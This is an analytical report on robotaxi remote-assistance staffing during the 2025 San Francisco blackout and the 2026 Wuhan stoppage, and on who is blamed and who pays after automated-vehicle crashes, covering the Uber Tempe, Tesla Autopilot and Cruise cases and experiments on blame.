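On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days. With a few dozen cars, unnecessary requests add almost no work for the assistants. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities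 Commission (CPUC) that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area on the day of the outage.

According to the company, the cars coped well for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that the mayor had demanded the suspension in a message to Waymo's co-chief executive.

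City records suggest that the trouble started earlier and lasted longer. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked the first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at about 2:20 p.m. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a stalled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, up from six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

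A second queue formed on Waymo's hotline for first responders. The city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 Waymos by hand. A company can therefore have enough remote assistants and still leave an ambulance waiting if it has too few people to answer the phone or fetch a car.

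Waymo probably had enough staff time to handle the total workload. If each of the roughly 7,000 dark signals its cars crossed that day had needed one 30-second answer, the work would have taken about 58 hours. Seventy people on duty from noon to 11 p.m. could supply 770 hours, although they also serve other cities. The backlog must have had a cause other than total workload, such as requests that arrived in bunches or took much longer than 30 seconds, or too few people trained to answer them.

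Philip Koopman gave Fortune (2025) much the same diagnosis, calling the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Missy Cummings, who ran the missile experiment and later advised the federal road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, the Cyprus Mail (2026) reports. Backup staff would have helped answer the questions, but they might have done less about robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noticed in pictures of the scene. Someone has to decide which car moves first, which an assistant who sees one car at a time can't do.

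### What regulators asked and what Waymo changed

A CPUC judge asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, for how long and why, how this had affected emergency services, and how the company would prevent it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative declined to give the number at a conference in January, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

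The often-repeated figure of 1,500 stalled robotaxis is wrong because it counts stops, not cars. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. It did not say how long they lasted, which matters because blocking a junction for forty minutes is a different problem from blocking it for three. At a city hearing in March, Waymo also declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars.

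Waymo has made two changes that address the queue directly. An internal alert now warns managers when questions about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can react sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer questions. The second change is better because the cars apparently didn't need to send those questions. SFCTA reports that Waymo has also given hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

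San Francisco wants the state to go further, and has asked for emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet and for exercises that test those plans with the city's own services. The request is reasonable because a plan that worked for 300 cars may fail with 3,000.

### Stoppages in 2026

The largest stoppage of 2026 had a different cause. On the evening of 31 March, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, where the company had more than 1,000. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, reports that the police blamed a "system failure". A commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which led the cars to stop where they were. Other vehicles hit some of them from behind, and one passenger spent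 almost two hours stuck on an elevated road because neither the SOS button nor the on-screen phone brought useful help.

No staffing ratio would have prevented this, because remote operators can't help a car they can't reach. China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and resumed them in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). The final draft of a national safety standard, completed in June, requires a car to rely on its onboard system when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. The rule would also have helped in San Francisco, where the connection worked but the answers came late.

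Heavy rain caused a smaller disruption in San Francisco on 18 November. Waymo paused its service at around 11 a.m. after cars blocked flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). This time Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Some cars still got stuck, but forecasts let a company prepare for a storm in a way that it can't prepare for a substation fire.

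### How rules set the limit

Some rules fix the number of vehicles one person can be responsible for. Germany allows a remote driver one vehicle at a time. American rules allow a remote pilot only one small drone at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. China's 2023 transport ministry guidelines require at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis. An inspector can check compliance with a fixed limit by counting, and a manager under pressure to cut costs has no room to interpret it loosely.

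A fixed limit works well for remote driving, because nobody can steer two cars at once. It works less well for remote assistance, where the right number depends on how often the cars need help and how long each request takes. A limit of three may be far too strict if each car needs help once a day, but could be too lenient if all three need it at once during a blackout. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to rename the job so that the limit doesn't apply. Pony.ai's figure of 20 is compatible with the Chinese guidelines only if its remote assistants don't count as safety officers under those guidelines, or if the authorities have allowed an exception.

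Other rules require operators to have enough people. American airlines must provide enough qualified dispatchers to ensure proper operational control of each flight, but they choose the number. They can adjust it for bad weather or better equipment, but they also make the first judgement of what is enough, and an inspector may find it hard to prove that an airline had too few. Under its proposed rule for drones flown out of sight, the FAA would decide case by case how many drones one operation may fly at once, so it could question the number before the flights take place.

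The most common approach to robotaxi assistance is not to regulate how many vehicles one person can help. The United States has no federal rule on remote assistance, and therefore no federal limit. German law also sets no maximum number of vehicles per technical supervisor, though the vehicles are already stopped when supervisors help them.

Rules California adopted in April 2026 require companies to respond to first responders within 30 seconds over a two-way link, and to direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. The dispatcher's 53-minute call to Waymo's hotline would clearly have breached the 30-second limit. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the state's fines for long obstructions of emergency services start in 2028 and can reach $10,000.

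A time limit is better than a ratio for this kind of work because it measures how quickly an ambulance crew gets a response, and it lets the company choose whether to add staff, run fewer cars, or build cars that need help less often. However, the 30-second limit applies only to requests from first responders, not to requests from the cars. A regulator could cover the cars' requests too by simulating a citywide blackout before a company enlarges its fleet and measuring how long the last car waits for help.

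Such a test would also assign responsibility to the right person. A tired Waymo assistant can log out, and the system gives her calls to her colleagues, but she can't take any cars off the road. If 900 cars are waiting and she works through them as fast as she safely can, she isn't to blame for the delay to the last one. Whoever decided how many cars 70 assistants would support can answer for that delay.

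## Who is blamed and who pays after a crash

Police and prosecutors usually start with whoever was closest to the crash, even when a manager deserves much of the blame. If Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone holds generally, they often stop there too, even when that person could have done very little to prevent it. Enough cases have now reached the courts to test whether the idea holds.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

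On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software did.

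| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 s | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 s | Classified her as a bicycle directly in its path, and held off braking for a second |
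| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the record of where Herzberg had been. It then predicted that she would stay where she was or, if a classification lasted long enough, that she would travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

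Uber deliberately added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The pause gave the system time to verify a hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. If the car had braked at the system's limit of 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, and the brakes had responded instantly, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39. Most pedestrians survive being hit at 18 mph.

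Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations.

Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash as well. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She last looked down six seconds before impact and kept looking down for five seconds, while the car travelled about 100 metres. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road whether or not the car alerted her.

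Accounts differ on what she was looking at. According to the NTSB, her phone records show she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was reading a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If they were right, her employer had given her something to look at besides the road.

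The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the cabin video that would have shown drivers looking away. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and that kind of repetition tends to make people stop watching. Under its rules, the board doesn't assign fault or blame, so its order of causes isn't a ranking of guilt.

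Prosecutors treated Uber and the person in the driver's seat differently. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision about charges to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. She sent the case back and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

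In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR, the prosecutor said Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

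Vasquez doesn't fit Elish's term neatly, because she had enough control to prevent a death and didn't use it. But the NTSB documented Uber's failures as thoroughly as hers, and only she has a criminal record.

### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Autopilot could not respond to traffic lights until Tesla added that function in 2020, so only the driver could have stopped the car at the light. A Tesla engineer testified that nobody applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

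The Associated Press reported from the same hearing that the car's sensors had registered a hand on the wheel. At the time, Autopilot measured attention mainly by that signal, so it would have classified Riad as attentive as he drove through the junction.

Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation* describes the case as probably the first American felony prosecution of a driver who was using such a system. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He faced more than seven years in prison, but the judge gave him two years' probation, including 90 days of house arrest. Fortune (2023) reports that he also had to pay $23,000 in restitution.

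Prosecutors brought no charges against Tesla. Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023) reports that lawyers saw the case as a warning to other drivers. It also quotes Lopez's widow, who blamed both Riad and Tesla and thought probation was too lenient. Her view seems fairer than the outcome, because Riad failed to do something any driver must do and Tesla sold a system that kept steering at 74 mph towards a light it could not respond to.

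### Benavides v. Tesla

Before 2025, Tesla had defended itself well in court by blaming drivers. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury put no blame on the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. That changed in 2025 with a case involving two people who were standing beside a parked car.

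On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly hurt.

McGee had ample opportunity to prevent the crash. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him 11 seconds at his speed. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 mph on that road. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while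 he pressed the accelerator.

The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking, and the plaintiffs' expert never firmly said that the braking system should have activated.

The record of McGee's earlier driving hurt Tesla more. In three months of ownership he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car shut off Autopilot because he had ignored its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Tesla also wrote in its manual that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access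 roads, yet the car let him use it on a two-lane country road.

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a block on using Autopilot outside suitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The brief argues that none of these was standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale could have prevented the crash. It adds that cars that brake for objects outside their lane might brake unnecessarily and cause other collisions.

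The point about false braking is reasonable. The rest is weaker, because since 2017 Cadillac had been selling a hands-free system that worked only on mapped highways and monitored the driver with a camera. Such a system would not have steered on Card Sound Road. But it might not have saved Benavides Leon. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could still have accelerated, and might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot.

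In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed $42.6 million for those losses. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

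The division of fault also determines how much the victims can collect. A 67% share comes to about $86 million, far more than most drivers or their insurers could pay. In a case like this, each percentage point of fault that a jury shifts from the manufacturer to the driver may therefore reduce what the victims receive.

A driver who sues over her own injuries would typically get nothing on the same 67–33 split, because most states bar recovery by a plaintiff who was mainly at fault, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were drivers, so in many cases a jury could find Tesla a third responsible without the company paying anything.

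### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In September the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still urging the court to set the verdict aside because of McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

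The punitive award is probably the easiest part to attack. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, but the plaintiffs tried the case on strict liability, which requires no fault. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla, also cites a 2025 Florida appeals court ruling that rejected punitive damages against the company over another Autopilot crash. The foundation argues that a maker that follows industry standards and keeps improving its warnings cannot have behaved outrageously. The 23 strikeouts are the best counterargument, because they showed Tesla that its warnings weren't working on this driver.

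The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The foundation would allow punitive damages no larger than the compensation.

| What the court might do | What Tesla would pay |
|---|---|
| Uphold the whole verdict | $242.6 million |
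| Limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of compensation | About $170 million |
| Limit them to the same amount as that share | About $85 million |
| Remove them | $42.6 million |
| Enter judgment for Tesla | Nothing |

These ratios use Tesla's $42.6 million share. If the court instead compared the $200 million in punitive damages with the full $129 million, they would be within the three-to-one limit. Even without punitive damages, the finding that a company can be partly liable for a crash the driver mostly caused would remain.

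### Settlements and charges since the verdict

Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits in the six months after the verdict, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. By July 2026 it had also settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash that led to a federal investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). Around the start of September it settled another over a car on Autopilot that hit a parked fire truck, avoiding a jury trial over Elon Musk's marketing claims (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

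The run of settlements suggests that Tesla has become less confident that juries will put all the blame on the driver. But a settlement isn't an admission of fault, and companies also settle weak claims.

Drivers still face criminal charges. In 2026 a Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. Her family sued both Tesla and the driver, who said the car had been on Autopilot (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). By early July prosecutors had charged him with manslaughter (Chen, 2026, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman*). The NTSB confirmed that he had overridden FSD. If he did so by pressing the accelerator, he was controlling the car's speed when it left the road, and his case would be a poor example of a person being blamed for what a machine did.

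### When nobody is in the seat

A police officer who stops an empty robotaxi has no driver to ticket. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but let it go because their citation books had no option for a driverless car. States have addressed this problem in several ways since the late 2010s.

| State | Who answers for a traffic offence by an empty car |
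|---|---|
| Arizona | The company that operates the car, which can receive a citation |
| California | The manufacturer, which since July 2026 can receive a "notice of noncompliance" |
| Florida | The automated driving system, which the law deems to be the operator |
| Texas | The owner of the automated driving system |

Florida's rule is the oddest, because a court still has to decide which company is responsible for the software. California's notice matters mainly because the manufacturer must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. Either action can hurt a company much more than a fine, as Waymo found when the department barred it from the freeways. In Austin, Waymo received the citations for passing school buses, and none went to a remote assistant.

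Traffic statutes don't usually decide who compensates the injured. The payer is easier to identify for a robotaxi than for a private Tesla, because one company often runs the software, the fleet and the remote centre, and carries the insurance. California requires companies that test or deploy automated vehicles to show that they can pay $5 million in damages.

Insurers already treat these companies much as they treat drivers. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, counted liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles. There were nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have produced about 78 and 26. Waymo's involvement calls for some caution, but the study shows that insurers can price insurance for a driverless fleet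 without first deciding whether a remote worker was at fault.

Cruise is the clearest case of authorities punishing a driverless-car company. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits. The company reportedly paid her at least $8 million, and later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted giving investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The federal penalties were for what Cruise told the government about the crash, not for how the car drove. Several executives lost their jobs, but prosecutors charged none of them.

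No remote assistant or remote driver appears to have faced a criminal charge or a personal lawsuit over a crash on a public road. One reason is that remote workers have played a part in few serious crashes. Another is that American employers generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, so an injured person has little reason to sue a worker with modest savings. Companies also settle early and can dismiss a worker quietly, so the lack of court cases doesn't show that remote workers escape blame.

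### How people divide blame in experiments

Psychologists have tested the crumple zone claim more directly by describing invented crashes to people and asking whom they blame. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars when Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had erred, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had erred, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore be too lenient towards faulty software, and suggest that federal safety rules would work better than lawsuits.

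In *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues asked whether people make allowances for drivers when automation has left them less able to respond. Participants recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash but still blamed her more than the car or its maker. The result is close to what Elish predicted and is the best experimental support for her claim.

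*Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (Franklin et al., 2021) found that participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes in difficult situations. People seem more lenient towards a machine when a human was there who might have caught its mistake. That is a problem for rules that add a supervisor mainly for reassurance, because a supervisor's presence may reduce the pressure on the manufacturer even if the supervisor can do little.

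Someone who reads a short description of a crash knows less about it than a juror does. The Benavides jury heard about strikeouts, missing features and Tesla's advertising before it divided the fault. It still gave the driver twice the company's share, as the experiments would lead us to expect, but it ordered the company to pay $243 million. The three experiments also concern people in the car, so we can't infer from them how the public would judge a remote assistant who answered one question.

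### How well the crumple zone fits

In the criminal cases over supervised cars, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel and apparently never the manufacturer. This fits part of Elish's argument. The drivers in Tempe, Gardena and Katy took all of the criminal blame for failures they shared with a company, but none of them clearly had the limited control that makes someone a crumple zone. The Tempe and Gardena drivers could have prevented the deaths by watching the road, and the Katy driver had overridden the system.

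Prosecutors tend to bring cases they expect to win, so this record would look much the same even if many other drivers took unfair blame. A driver who saw a stationary car and waited for her own car to brake, as some did in Volvo's experiment, might never be charged, so she may not appear in court records. She might just lose her insurance discount and believe for the rest of her life that the crash was her fault.

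Companies have increasingly paid in civil cases. The Chamber of Commerce complains in its brief that the law is turning manufacturers into insurers against reckless drivers, which is roughly the opposite of Elish's worry. Both can be right about the same crash. A jury may assign most of the blame to the driver and still make the company pay most of the damages, because the company can afford it and the jury wants to punish it.

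The two 737 MAX crashes are another counterexample, because early criticism of the crews did not keep Boeing from paying. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. About $1.8 billion of that went to its airline customers and $500 million to the families of the dead. Prosecutors charged only one individual, the Boeing technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Many of the families thought he was a scapegoat for more senior people, which suggests that blame can also be shifted onto an employee who was not at the controls.

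Remote workers who drive are more exposed to liability than those who only advise, especially in Germany, where the law presumes that a remote driver, like any other driver, was at fault. If the video freezes and a remote driver's car then hits someone, her best defence may be the latency records, which her employer will hold.
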